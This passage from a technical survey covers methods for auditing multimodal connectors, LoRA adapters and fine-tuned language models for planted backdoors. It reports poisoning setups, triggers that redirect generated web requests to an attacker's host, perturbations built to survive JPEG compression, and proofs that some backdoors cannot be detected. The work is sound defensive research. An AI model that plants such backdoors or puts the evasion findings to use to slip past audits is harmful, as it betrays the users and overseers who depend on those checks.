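DECREE assumes a fixed trigger that works on almost any image. Later methods extend the search to other components:

- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, scan text encoders. They found that a trigger word attracts most of the encoder's attention, which makes the vectors for all the words in the sentence unusually similar. Their method, AMDET, inserts an artificial word vector into ordinary sentences and adjusts it to try to produce this effect.
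- *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines CLIP classifiers that somebody else has adapted by training a short prompt, leaving the encoders untouched. It reconstructs a possible trigger for each category, using images unrelated to the classifier's task.
- Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, look for a single perturbation that misleads a CLIP model on many images. In a backdoored model, such perturbations tend to push images towards the attacker's target, which identifies it. A targeted repair then reduced the success rate of one strong attack from 98.36% to 0.49%.

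AMDET had an F1 score of 89.9% on 3,600 backdoored and benign models. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged models that are backdoored and the share of backdoored models that the method flags. If the two shares were equal, about one flagged model in ten would be clean, and the method would miss about one backdoored model in ten. A scan takes around five minutes on a consumer graphics card, which is fast enough to screen downloads.

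AMDET also found features in OpenAI's official CLIP model that behave like backdoors, although nobody planted them. A successful search of this kind therefore doesn't prove that somebody planted one. AMDET tries to exclude these accidental features by checking how quickly the effect weakens when the recovered vector changes.

*CLIP-Inspector* is the closest of these methods to a connector audit, because it looks for a backdoor in a small trained part attached to clean encoders. But it checks one category at a time, and a chatbot has no list of categories to check.

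DECREE's main sign might not distinguish poisoned connectors from clean ones either. Wang and colleagues' attack computes a separate perturbation for each input, so there may be no single patch to find. The perturbation also acts on the image before it enters the encoder, so if an attacker can make many images produce nearly the same vector after a poisoned connector, the same may be possible after a clean one. The difference is in the text that the language model writes from that vector, so a search on a connector should look for a common answer as well as a common vector.

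As a baseline, Wang and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that would make a clean PandaGPT connector produce "This is a backdoor" for many inputs. The attack never worked on images or recordings, but it worked on 97% of text inputs. Success in a similar search on a suspect connector would therefore be notable evidence of a backdoor if the search perturbed images, but almost no evidence if it perturbed text embeddings.

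### Testing live inputs and training examples

Other methods check each input as it arrives, or the examples in a training set, rather than the component itself. They are less useful before deployment, when the auditor has no triggered inputs. But if one of them flags a real input and the auditor confirms that this input activates hidden behaviour, the auditor knows that the component has a backdoor.

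#### Trap on Text

A model that has really looked at an image and read a question should change its answer when the question changes. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, built a test called Trap on Text around this idea. It judges one image and question at a time:

1. Record the model's answer to the original question.
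2. Replace every token of the question with a random one, keep the image, and record the new answer.
3. Look for a phrase of at least a set length that appears in both answers.
4. If there is one, compare the model's uncertainty in the two cases, and flag the input if the difference is below a threshold.

The test measures uncertainty by entropy, averaged over the $T$ tokens of an answer:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i} p_t^{(i)} \log p_t^{(i)}$$

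Here $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability of token $i$ at position $t$. A nonsense question usually makes a model less certain, but a model responding to a visual trigger stays confident.

Rong and colleagues used LoRA adapters to plant backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, with either a visible patch or a faint pattern over the whole image as the trigger. They poisoned 10% of the training examples so that the trigger would make the model refuse to answer. Across eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 91–100% to at most 0.3%. Accuracy on clean questions fell by no more than 0.01 percentage points, so there were very few false alarms. Three other methods, which try to clean the image, left success rates of at least 69%.

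With only 1% of examples poisoned, 4.8% of attacks with the patch and 1.7% of those with the faint pattern still succeeded. When Rong and colleagues varied the wording of the refusal, which makes repeated phrases rarer, about 4% of attacks succeeded.

These results may not carry over to the poisoned connectors. The test relies on the trigger working with any question, whereas Wang and colleagues' attack pairs each perturbed input with a matching prompt. If the backdoor depends on that prompt, random tokens would keep it from activating and the test would pass the input as clean. Rong and colleagues tried a trigger that combined a patch with an extra word in the question, and Trap on Text still reduced its success rate from 32% to 4.5%, but that attack was weak even without the defense. False alarms could also be more common in captioning, since a model may describe the image even when the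 request is garbled.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues, in *PurMM*, try to recover the correct answer rather than only block the wrong one. They found that a visual trigger attracts an abnormal amount of attention in the deeper layers of the language model. They set the visual tokens that attract this attention to zero and run the model again. Their trigger was a small black square, which affects only a few tokens. A perturbation spread over the whole image may leave no small group of tokens to remove.

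#### STEP

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests recordings sent to speech models that return only a label, such as a speaker's name. It changes each recording in two ways and counts how often the label changes.

The first change mixes the recording $x$ with other speech:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha x + (1 - \alpha)\, x_{\text{other}}$$

STEP changes each recording in two ways and checks whether the label changes. The first is to mix in other audio. This should confuse a model that relies on the speaker's voice, but a strong trigger may keep producing the attacker's label. The second is to add noise, echo or a similar distortion that leaves the speaker recognisable. A clean recording should keep its label, while a delicate trigger may stop working. STEP uses 15 mixtures and 11 distortions, so it needs 26 queries for each recording. It learns the normal pattern of label changes from clean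 recordings and flags inputs that depart from it.

Across seven attacks on a speaker-recognition model, STEP had an average AUC of 0.979. It combines mixing and distortion, and neither was enough by itself. For a trigger based on room echo, mixing alone had an AUC of 0.58 and distortion alone 0.94. For a steady tone, mixing alone reached 0.998 and distortion alone 0.895. When the researchers played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and captured them on three phones, STEP detected every one that still activated the backdoor.

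Its two error rates averaged 4.5% at the threshold where they were equal. That is low for a comparison of methods but high for a service in daily use, which would get about 450 false alarms for each real attack if one recording in 10,000 contained a trigger. On speech-command models with other architectures, the error rate rose to 10–12%.

A backdoor test designed for one modality can fail in another. One of the methods that STEP outperformed, designed for images, checks whether the label stays the same when the input is amplified. It did no better than chance on the main speech model, which adjusts every recording to a standard level and so cancels the amplification. On a speech system without that adjustment, its AUC was above 0.98. An auditor who applies an image test to a connector's audio input should first confirm that it detects a backdoor they planted themselves.

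#### TCAP

*TCAP*, presented at ICML in 2026, finds poisoned training examples without labels or clean data. It measures how much of a multimodal model's attention goes to the system instructions, the image and the user's question. Poisoned examples disturb the normal balance, whatever the trigger looks like. TCAP fits a statistical model to each attention head's values to find the heads that separate the examples into distinct groups, then combines those heads' votes to decide which examples to remove.

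This approach suits a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data. Someone who buys a finished adapter can use the approach only if the publisher discloses the training examples, as the replay schemes require.

The table lists what each method judges and what the defender needs to run it.

| Method | What it judges | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE | An image encoder | The encoder and some images |
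| AMDET | A text encoder | The encoder and some sentences |
| *CLIP-Inspector* | A prompt-tuned CLIP classifier | The model, its categories and unrelated images |
| Trap on Text | A live image and question | Answers with token probabilities |
| *PurMM* | A live image | The model's attention and visual tokens |
| *STEP* | A live recording | Labels and some clean recordings |
| *TCAP* | Training examples | The training set and the model's attention |

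### What held-out inputs can show

Clean inputs that the publisher has not seen can reveal several kinds of fault, but each has ordinary causes.

| Observation | Possible ordinary cause | Useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy below the advertised figure | Overfitting, or inputs unlike the training data | Test inputs closer to the advertised task |
| The same odd phrase in unrelated answers | A habit learned from repetitive training data | Measure the phrase's probability on new inputs |
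| Answers that change after harmless edits | Ambiguous inputs, or a weak encoder | Make the same edits with another connector for the same task |

Accuracy is the weakest of these signs, since poisoning didn't noticeably lower the PandaGPT connectors' captioning scores. Small differences are also hard to measure. If a connector answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points.

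Recurring answers are more informative because they may expose the target itself, although they depend on the backdoor leaking.

An auditor can learn more from making harmless edits to triggered inputs than to ordinary ones. An ordinary photograph can keep a stable caption after a crop whether or not the connector has a backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' attack, saving the perturbed photographs as JPEG files, even at fairly high quality, reduced the attack success rate to zero, as did a moderate blur. Reducing the colour depth to six bits per channel had no effect, and 82% of the attacks still worked at five bits. A deployed system could therefore caption each image before and after several edits and examine those whose captions change completely, though an attacker can design perturbations to survive the edits they expect.

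Adding more held-out inputs of the same kind doesn't help if none of them comes near the poisoned region, so good results don't rule out a backdoor that works almost every time.

For a small connector, an auditor may do better to make a reference by training a new connector on trusted data for the same encoder and language model. The auditor can then compare the two connectors' answers, though not their weights directly. The new connector's answers would show how often a clean connector gives inconsistent results across modalities, how many captions change after a crop, and which odd phrases come from the language model rather than the connector under audit.

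## Telling a malicious change from a legitimate one

Suppose two customers each receive an adapter that makes a coding assistant send its web requests to a new address. One customer asked for this because it was moving its servers, but the other didn't, and its requests now go to an attacker. The two weight changes could be identical, in which case no measurement of weights or outputs can tell them apart, so the auditor also needs to know what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

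The tests described so far make no formal use of that information. A drift threshold or a trained weight classifier compares the component with other fine-tunes and flags anything unusual as suspicious. Comparing internal representations can suggest what a change is about, but the auditor still has to decide whether it belongs in the component. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests a method that gives the auditor a written statement of purpose to judge the change against.

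### The brief and the page

In Bulut's setting, a team has a base model it trusts, a fine-tuned version from a supplier, and a brief that describes in a few sentences what the fine-tuning should change. The team has to decide whether the fine-tune does anything security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover.

Bulut's earlier experiments showed why judging a single model is difficult. A large language model (LLM) that could analyse the weights of a backdoored and a clean fine-tune side by side picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models. It often found the changed output but did not label it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger.

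For the main study, Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, 1,520 times, producing 1,424 full fine-tunes and 96 LoRA adapters. The model writes code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase makes the code contact a host ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" host named in the task. Bulut checked each model's behaviour and kept the 1,462 that had learned what they were meant to, including 47 of the 48 full fine-tunes with the main backdoor.

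The review works as follows:

1. A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's.
2. In each layer, it factors the changes to the matrices that write to the model's internal state, and keeps the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix and the 32 most changed neurons. It scores every direction against the vocabulary and lists 40 tokens that match closely, favouring those that clean fine-tunes rarely affect.
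3. It takes the 115 different tokens in the reference answers to six ordinary tasks. For each token $a$, it feeds the token's vector $e_a$ into the last feed-forward layer of both models and subtracts the results:

$$d_a = F_{\text{tuned}}(e_a) - F_{\text{base}}(e_a)$$

4. It scores $d_a$ against the whole vocabulary, standardises the scores, and lists the five tokens that the change raises most.
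5. It compares the top token's score, $z$, with the same token's scores in 22 clean fine-tunes, which have mean $\bar{z}$ and standard deviation $d$:

$$\text{out} = \frac{z - \bar{z}}{\max(d,\, 0.5)}$$

6. It sorts the tokens $a$ by this value and prints the top 40 rows below the list from step 2, which gives a page of 80 rows.
7. An LLM reads the brief, the six tasks and the page. It returns up to three findings, each with the rows that support it, and its probability that the fine-tune makes a security-relevant change outside the brief. A probability above 50% counts as a flag.

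On one backdoored model's page, the row for "test" listed five forms of "invalid". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes had "invalid" among its top five in that row. Every host name in the six tasks ends in "test", so a reader can infer that the backdoor replaces "test" with "invalid" in host names. The page can't show the trigger, because the script evaluates single tokens without any surrounding text.

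### What the reviewer flagged

Bulut finalized the page, the prompt and the criteria for success before building the test set. The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no tools. Under the standard brief, the fine-tuning was supposed to improve web-request code without changing where requests go. The table covers only full fine-tunes.

| Fine-tunes and conditions | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
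| Main backdoor, brief allows this redirect | 1 of 47 |
| Main backdoor, brief allows a redirect to a different domain | 42 of 47 |
| Main backdoor, rows showing the substitution removed | 0 of 47 |
| Main backdoor, as many other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Clean, trained on some tasks that ask for ".invalid" hosts | 5 of 640 |
| Harmless hidden rule | 0 of 16 |

In all 40 cases in the first row, the reviewer's first finding described the substitution correctly. The false positive rate was 2.2% on 320 clean models, which let Bulut bound the true rate below 4.1% at 95% confidence. The tests with 4, 13 or 50 clean components were too small to give a bound nearly as tight.

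The weights were the same under all three briefs, so only the brief can explain why the flags fell from 40 to 1 when it permitted the redirect. When the brief instead permitted something unrelated, such as requests to a new partner's servers, the reviewer still flagged 14 of 15 backdoored models.

The harmless rules come closest to the case that is difficult for other tests. A trigger phrase made these models rename a variable or add a routine header to their requests. Like backdoors, these rules have a trigger and a target output, so a detector that reacts to hidden rules could well flag them. Tokens from the rule appeared on 12 of the 16 pages. In four reviews the first finding described the harmless rule, but the reviewer put the probability of a security problem at 10% or less. With only 16 models, the true rate of false alarms on such rules could be as high as 21%.

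Bulut included models trained on ".invalid" hosts to check whether the reviewer would flag a word just because it was common in the training data. The page hardly ever listed the word for these models, probably because the base model already used such hosts when a task required them and had nothing new to learn. The reviewer therefore had few chances to make this mistake, so the result is less informative than it looks.

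In most false alarms, the reviewer mistook an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", for a substitution in a host name or path. Under a different brief, the reviewer again flagged five of the seven clean models in the table's sixth row, so repeating the review would not remove most of these errors.

Performance on other backdoors depended on how closely they resembled the main one.

| Hidden change | Flagged |
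|---|---|
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to a telemetry server | 6 of 15 |
| Callback address added to the URL | 2 of 8 |
| Error check that no longer checks anything | 0 of 8 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |

A different LLM proposed the callback address and the broken error check to test the page on backdoors its designer had not chosen. The page works best for rules that replace one whole token with another at a position it evaluates. The instructions also helped with redirects, because both the brief and the prompt's definition of "security-relevant" mention where requests go.

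Bulut assumes that the brief is correct, which is reasonable for commissioned work because the customer writes it. The nearest equivalent for a downloaded adapter is the publisher's description, and the publisher may be the attacker. Users can instead write a brief based on their own needs. For example, someone who wants an adapter for summarising contracts can state that it should not add links, recommend companies or change what the model refuses, whatever the publisher claims.

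### Why size failed and content worked

The pages of backdoored models contained no larger anomalies than those of clean ones. The "out" value of the highest row in the answer-token table ranged from 5.3 to 12.6 for backdoored models and from 4.4 to 12.8 for clean ones. A threshold of 14.2, which Bulut had set on earlier models to avoid false alarms, caught none of the 47 backdoored models.

The overlap results from how the script selects rows. At each of 115 positions, it picks the most strongly raised of 262,144 vocabulary tokens, then it puts the most unusual of those 115 first, so even a clean fine-tune will have something extreme at the top. When Bulut compared each clean reference with the others, the top row for each reference scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The row that linked "test" with "invalid" scored 9.9, well inside that range. The next row showed comparison operators after a comma,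 which is irrelevant to a search for redirected requests.

Bulut also wrote a short rule that checks the content without an LLM. It looks for a new word at a token belonging to a host name or path, and multiplies the row's score by the number of forms of that word in the row. With five forms of "invalid", the example scores $9.9 \times 5 = 49.5$. The rule caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, as many as the LLM, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over all the main comparisons, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on models that should and should not be flagged) was 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for the LLM, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit seems to come from turning the weight change into words, which either a rule or an LLM can then compare with the brief.

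Bulut repeated a small version of the experiment on a larger model, Gemma 3 1B, with nine backdoored and 27 clean fine-tunes. The LLM classified all 36 correctly under the standard brief. This time the highest row score alone also separated them perfectly at the threshold of 14.2, with scores of 15.2 to 27.7 for backdoored models and 4.7 to 12.2 for clean ones. The host-word rule, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the 27 clean models. The LLM used the same prompt for both model sizes and had no threshold to adjust.

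### Twelve runs on ordinary tasks

Bulut also gave the reviewer a page based on the models' behaviour. The base model and the fine-tune each read the six ordinary tasks with their reference answers, which takes twelve runs in total. None of the tasks contains the trigger. At every position in an answer, a script records each token $v$ for which

$$\frac{\max(p_{\text{tuned}}(v),\, 10^{-4})}{\max(p_{\text{base}}(v),\, 10^{-4})} \geq 2$$

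The script pairs each raised token with the answer token at that position, discards any pair found in fewer than three tasks, and prints the rest in the same format as the weight page. This combines clean-set probing with a search for leakage, and the auditor doesn't have to know the target output.

| Fine-tunes | Flagged from the weight page | Flagged from the output page |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
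| Backdoored, LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, full fine-tunes | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Clean, LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Using the output page, the reviewer flagged one of a further 160 clean full fine-tunes. For 45 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, the first pair on that page was "test" and "invalid". The backdoor had made the attacker's word more likely on ordinary tasks, even though the models almost always answered correctly when the trigger was absent.

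The evidence that the output page is better for full fine-tunes is weak. Seven backdoored models were flagged only from the output page and one only from the weight page. If the two pages were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance with probability

$$\frac{2\,(1 + 8)}{2^8} \approx 0.07$$

The counts also imply that the reviewer flagged 39 of the 47 models from both pages and the other 8 from only one. A defender who can do both reviews can catch models that either review alone would miss.

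The difference for adapters is far too large to be chance. It arose because Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, while the most useful part of the weight page evaluates the last feed-forward layer. That layer was identical in both copies, so that part of the page was empty. The remaining part listed a form of "invalid" for only seven of the 48 backdoored adapters, and the reviewer flagged none of those seven.

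Adapter weights can still contain evidence of a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier detects poisoned adapters from attention matrices alone, although it needs labelled examples and returns only a score. A page designed for attention changes might do better than Bulut's, and the existing page might do better on adapters that also modify the feed-forward layers. Neither option has been tested comparably.

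The output comparison worked because the six tasks contained the host names that the backdoor changes. If the backdoor had affected only database code, those twelve runs might not have revealed it. Bulut also didn't test either page against an attacker who knew about it. The experiment shows that a defender who has the parent and skips a few runs on ordinary inputs may miss backdoors that are easy to find, but it doesn't establish that behaviour is generally better evidence than weights.

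The output comparison should be fairly easy to adapt to a connector. An auditor could run the language model with each connector on the same photographs, with the same reference captions, and list the words that the audited connector makes more likely in several unrelated captions. A brief for a connector can be short, because describing images accurately does not require it to favour any particular sentence.

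### Edits that look alike in the weights

Other audits show how often a legitimate change can look like a harmful one. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, studied models whose owners had removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests, usually by editing the weights directly. One of the audit's two signals is the share of the weight change's squared norm that lies in its strongest direction:

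$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

averaged over the attention-output and feed-forward-output matrices in the middle layers. Removing refusal tends to concentrate the change in one direction, which raises $E_1$. With a threshold of 0.5, this signal caught 90% of 57 altered models and flagged 22% of 37 benign ones.

The signal responds to any edit concentrated in a few directions. Hurtado showed this with a model whose refusals had been restored by safety training. The model refused every harmful test request, compared with 12% for the version without that training, yet $E_1$ was 1, its maximum. An audit based on $E_1$ would have flagged the safety training as malicious. $E_1$ is also at least $1/r$ for a LoRA adapter of rank $r$, so any rank-1 or rank-2 adapter reaches the threshold in every matrix it modifies, whatever it has learned.

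*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that benign adaptation can produce both weight anomalies and changes concentrated in a few directions. Besides checking for anomalies, its scanner looks for suspicious tokens and runs the model to see what text follows them. It does not give its most serious verdict based on anomalies alone.

Hurtado's second signal measures whether the model still represents harmful and harmless requests differently, along the direction associated with refusal. Adding the two signals, after putting them on a common scale, raised the true positive rate to 93% and lowered the false positive rate to 14%. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, the rates were 90% and 11%. The first threshold falsely flagged 3 of 26 ordinary fine-tunes and 2 of 9 merged models. None of the 37 benign models was safety-trained, so the false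 positive rate could be higher on a site that hosts many safety-trained models. Hurtado recommends using a flag to start a manual review, not to reject the model.

A defender can learn more from the direction of a weight change by comparing it with fine-tunes whose purpose is known. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, call their version of this TRACE. They make reference fine-tunes that comply with harmful requests, others that refuse them, and others trained on ordinary tasks. They average the weight changes in each group, then combine the refusing and ordinary averages equally into a single harmless reference, $\mu_N$. If $\mu_C$ is the average for harmful compliance, they approximate the suspect's weight change as

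$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\, \mu_C + \gamma_N\, \mu_N, \qquad \gamma_C, \gamma_N \geq 0$$

and calculate the score

$$s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

If the best fit has coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the score is 0.75.

A control experiment tested TRACE on pairs of fine-tunes that differed only in intent. Both models in a pair had the same harmful prompts, the same ordinary examples in the same order and the same random seed, but one learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.744 for the size of the weight change. It could therefore use the weights to distinguish models that learned opposite responses to the same prompts, which $E_1$ failed to do.

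That ability didn't extend to backdoors. On models with a trigger for toxic responses, TRACE's AUC was 0.232, so it usually gave clean models the higher score. Reversing the score would raise the AUC to 0.768, but a defender would need labelled backdoored models to know to reverse it. Bao and colleagues added the average of 24 fine-tunes with the same backdoor as a third reference, which raised the AUC to 0.721. Results for individual models ranged from 0.563 to 0.990, and eight backdoored references were not enough. A defender can use TRACE to identify which kind of training a weight change resembles, but only among the kinds its references cover, and a defender with 24 examples of an attack would already know a lot about it.

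### Auditors that investigate

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an LLM agent for companies that offer fine-tuning to customers. The agent can gather its own evidence by reading the training data, querying the parent and fine-tuned models, running a safety benchmark, and writing code. It then gives the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

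Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditing agent detected the harmful ones 56.2% of the time. A model with a backdoor for insecure code received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that the agent's LLM had probably learned about the dangers of such "sleeper agents" from documents in its training. In one audit, the agent found the trigger in the fine-tuning data and added it to a set of harmful requests, which raised the share of harmful responses from 6% to 40%.

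The agent did much worse without the training data. When it could only query the two models, it detected 1.4% of harmful fine-tunes at the same false positive rate, and its AUC was 0.563, close to guessing. Most people who download an adapter are in this position. Combining audits also improved detection. With the training data and access to both models, a single audit detected 5.6% of the harmful fine-tunes without any false alarms, while an agent that reviewed ten such audits detected 49.4%.

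Some of the false alarms involved real problems. One model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset, with nothing malicious added. When the agent sent it a request in a simple letter-substitution code, it listed ways to destroy property, while the parent model decoded the request and refused. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests in that language, though its answers were mostly incoherent. Training can weaken safeguards without anyone intending it, so an auditor who finds harmful behaviour still doesn't know whether somebody planted it, though that may not matter much for the decision to deploy.

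In another case, the agent did not know the purpose of the training. One benign dataset taught a model to write vulnerable code for security courses. The agent gave it 6 out of 10 in one audit, partly because the model also wrote vulnerable code for ordinary requests. If the agent had been briefed that vulnerable examples were expected only in course material, it could have distinguished the intended behaviour from the side effect.

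The 1% false-alarm rate is also based on few models. It comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of the same five benign fine-tunes, and another benign fine-tune could consistently score high.

Abstentions can make a false positive rate look better than it is. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested two LLM auditors on clean public models and on models with a backdoor in a few edited neurons. According to Bulut, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 edited models and one of 103 clean ones, but it abstained on the other 102 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of the edited models and two of the clean ones. Zeng and colleagues also turned the LLMs' approach into an automatic test based on unusual neurons. One version caught 86% of the edited models in its test set but also flagged 32% of the clean ones.

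### What the error rates mean for a large collection

Suppose a platform screens 10,000 adapters, 10 of which have a backdoor, using a test with the 85% true positive rate and 2.2% false positive rate from Bulut's weight page.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 220 | 9,770 | 9,990 |

The platform would find eight or nine of the backdoors and raise about 220 false alarms. If $\pi$ is the share of adapters with a backdoor, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged adapter has a backdoor is

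$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.85}{0.001 \times 0.85 + 0.999 \times 0.022} \approx 3.7\%$$

or about one in 27. An adapter that passes is safer than before, but not by as much as the numbers might suggest. Its chance of having a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,500.

These rates come from full fine-tunes of one small model, and the weight page found no backdoors in adapters. The output comparison happened to have nearly the same rates on adapters, flagging 41 of 48 backdoored ones and 1 of 48 clean ones. But with only 48 clean adapters, its false positive rate could be as high as 9.5%, which would mean about 950 false alarms. The share of backdoored adapters is also invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If one adapter in ten had a backdoor, 81% of flags would be correct.

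Public sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. At a 2.2% false positive rate, 200,000 clean adapters would produce 4,400 false alarms. If one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.085% for at least half the flags to be correct. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need to test about 3,500 clean adapters without a false alarm, roughly eleven times the number of clean models in Bulut's main test.

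The harm from a false alarm also depends on who is using the test. Someone choosing between three similar adapters can discard the flagged one and lose little. A platform that removes 220 honest publishers' work to catch eight or nine attackers will soon face pressure to turn the test off, so it needs a second stage that checks each flag.

A finding stated in words makes that second stage practical. If the reviewer reports that an adapter replaces ".test" with ".invalid", the auditor has a candidate target output. The auditor can then write new tasks with different host names and measure how much more likely the adapter is than the parent to make that replacement. If a finding about "root" or "list" is mistaken, these tests should usually show no consistent increase, and the auditor can dismiss it after a few runs.

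## What remains when the attacker knows the tests

Most of the error rates reported so far were measured on backdoors that weren't designed to pass the test. An adaptive attacker knows the audit and trains the component to pass it. Wang and colleagues trained their connector to stay close to the clean one in its weights and in its behaviour on clean inputs, which are the quantities a simple audit measures.

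### Which tests researchers have tried against such an attacker

Several of the tests in earlier sections have little or no evidence of this kind behind them.

| Test | Result when the attack took the test into account |
|---|---|
| Spectral statistics of an adapter | Not tested |
| Judging the weight change against a written brief | Not tested |
| Khilar's vocabulary scan | The trigger no longer ranked first, and the backdoor still worked |
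| Flagging merged adapters that modify unusual matrices | An attacker can disguise the combination |
| Replacing the question with random tokens | About 4% of attacks succeeded when the refusals varied |
| Editing images before captioning them | Most attacks succeeded again |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that their spectral detector assumes a non-adaptive attacker. They expect that an attacker could spread the malicious change more evenly and that this would weaken the backdoor somewhat, but they didn't measure either effect.

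The last row shows that a test against an unprepared attacker can be very misleading. JPEG compression had reduced the success rate of Wang and colleagues' perturbed images to zero, but when they designed the perturbations to withstand compression, 82.5% to 93.0% succeeded, depending on the image quality. The success rate was 97% to 98% with blurring and about 99% with reduced colour depth.

### What "undetectable" means

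Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether any detector could win this contest. They define a backdoor relative to an honest training algorithm, and it consists of two further algorithms:

- **Backdoor** trains on the same data and returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ together with a secret key.
- **Activate** uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde{h}$ gives the opposite answer.

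The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier $h$. Efficient means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$, a number that sets the level of security. If a test $A$ outputs 1 when it flags a model, the requirement is

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \leq \text{negl}(n)$$

where $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$.

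These two probabilities are the true and false positive rates. A test that flags 90% of the backdoored models must therefore flag almost exactly 90% of the clean ones. Combining several efficient tests doesn't help, because the combination is itself an efficient test.

Black-box undetectability applies to tests based only on a model's inputs and outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger because it applies even to tests with access to every weight.

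### Black-box and white-box results

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in a model produced by any training procedure, assuming only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature. If so, it gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Nobody without the private signing key can feasibly find an input on which the two models differ, so counting target outputs, measuring their probabilities and searching for triggers would all fail.

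A defender who can read the network may still find the signature check. A single-matrix connector like PandaGPT's can't contain such a check, because a linear function can't decide whether a signature is valid. An adapter modifies a deep, nonlinear network, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

The white-box results cover much narrower kinds of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer of random features:

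$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution that contains a secret direction. Distinguishing the two distributions is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much of post-quantum cryptography depends. The attacker does the rest of the training honestly, so an auditor who has the weights and the training data still can't tell which distribution was used. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, based on a different hardness assumption.

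These white-box backdoors have a weakness that the signature version lacks. The attacker activates them by adding the same key to any input, so a defender who obtains an ordinary input and its triggered version can recover the key by subtraction, then confirm the backdoor on other inputs.

### Extensions to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, including for language models, provided that the trainer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa object that this is far from practical and that honest models must be obfuscated too (*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). An ordinary adapter doesn't need obfuscation,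 so a defender could refuse obfuscated components.

Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 paper for not comparing what people can do with and without the key. In the paper's lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, even though it is undetectable.

Their own construction does give the owner an advantage, and it remains hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. It applies to networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ outputs. For any test at all,

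$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \leq \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. If $n$ is a million and $m$ is 100, the square root is 0.01, so apart from those factors the test could do only one percentage point better than guessing. The later layers must also neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor is a vector that its owner can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. It makes different inputs look alike and doesn't produce a chosen sentence.

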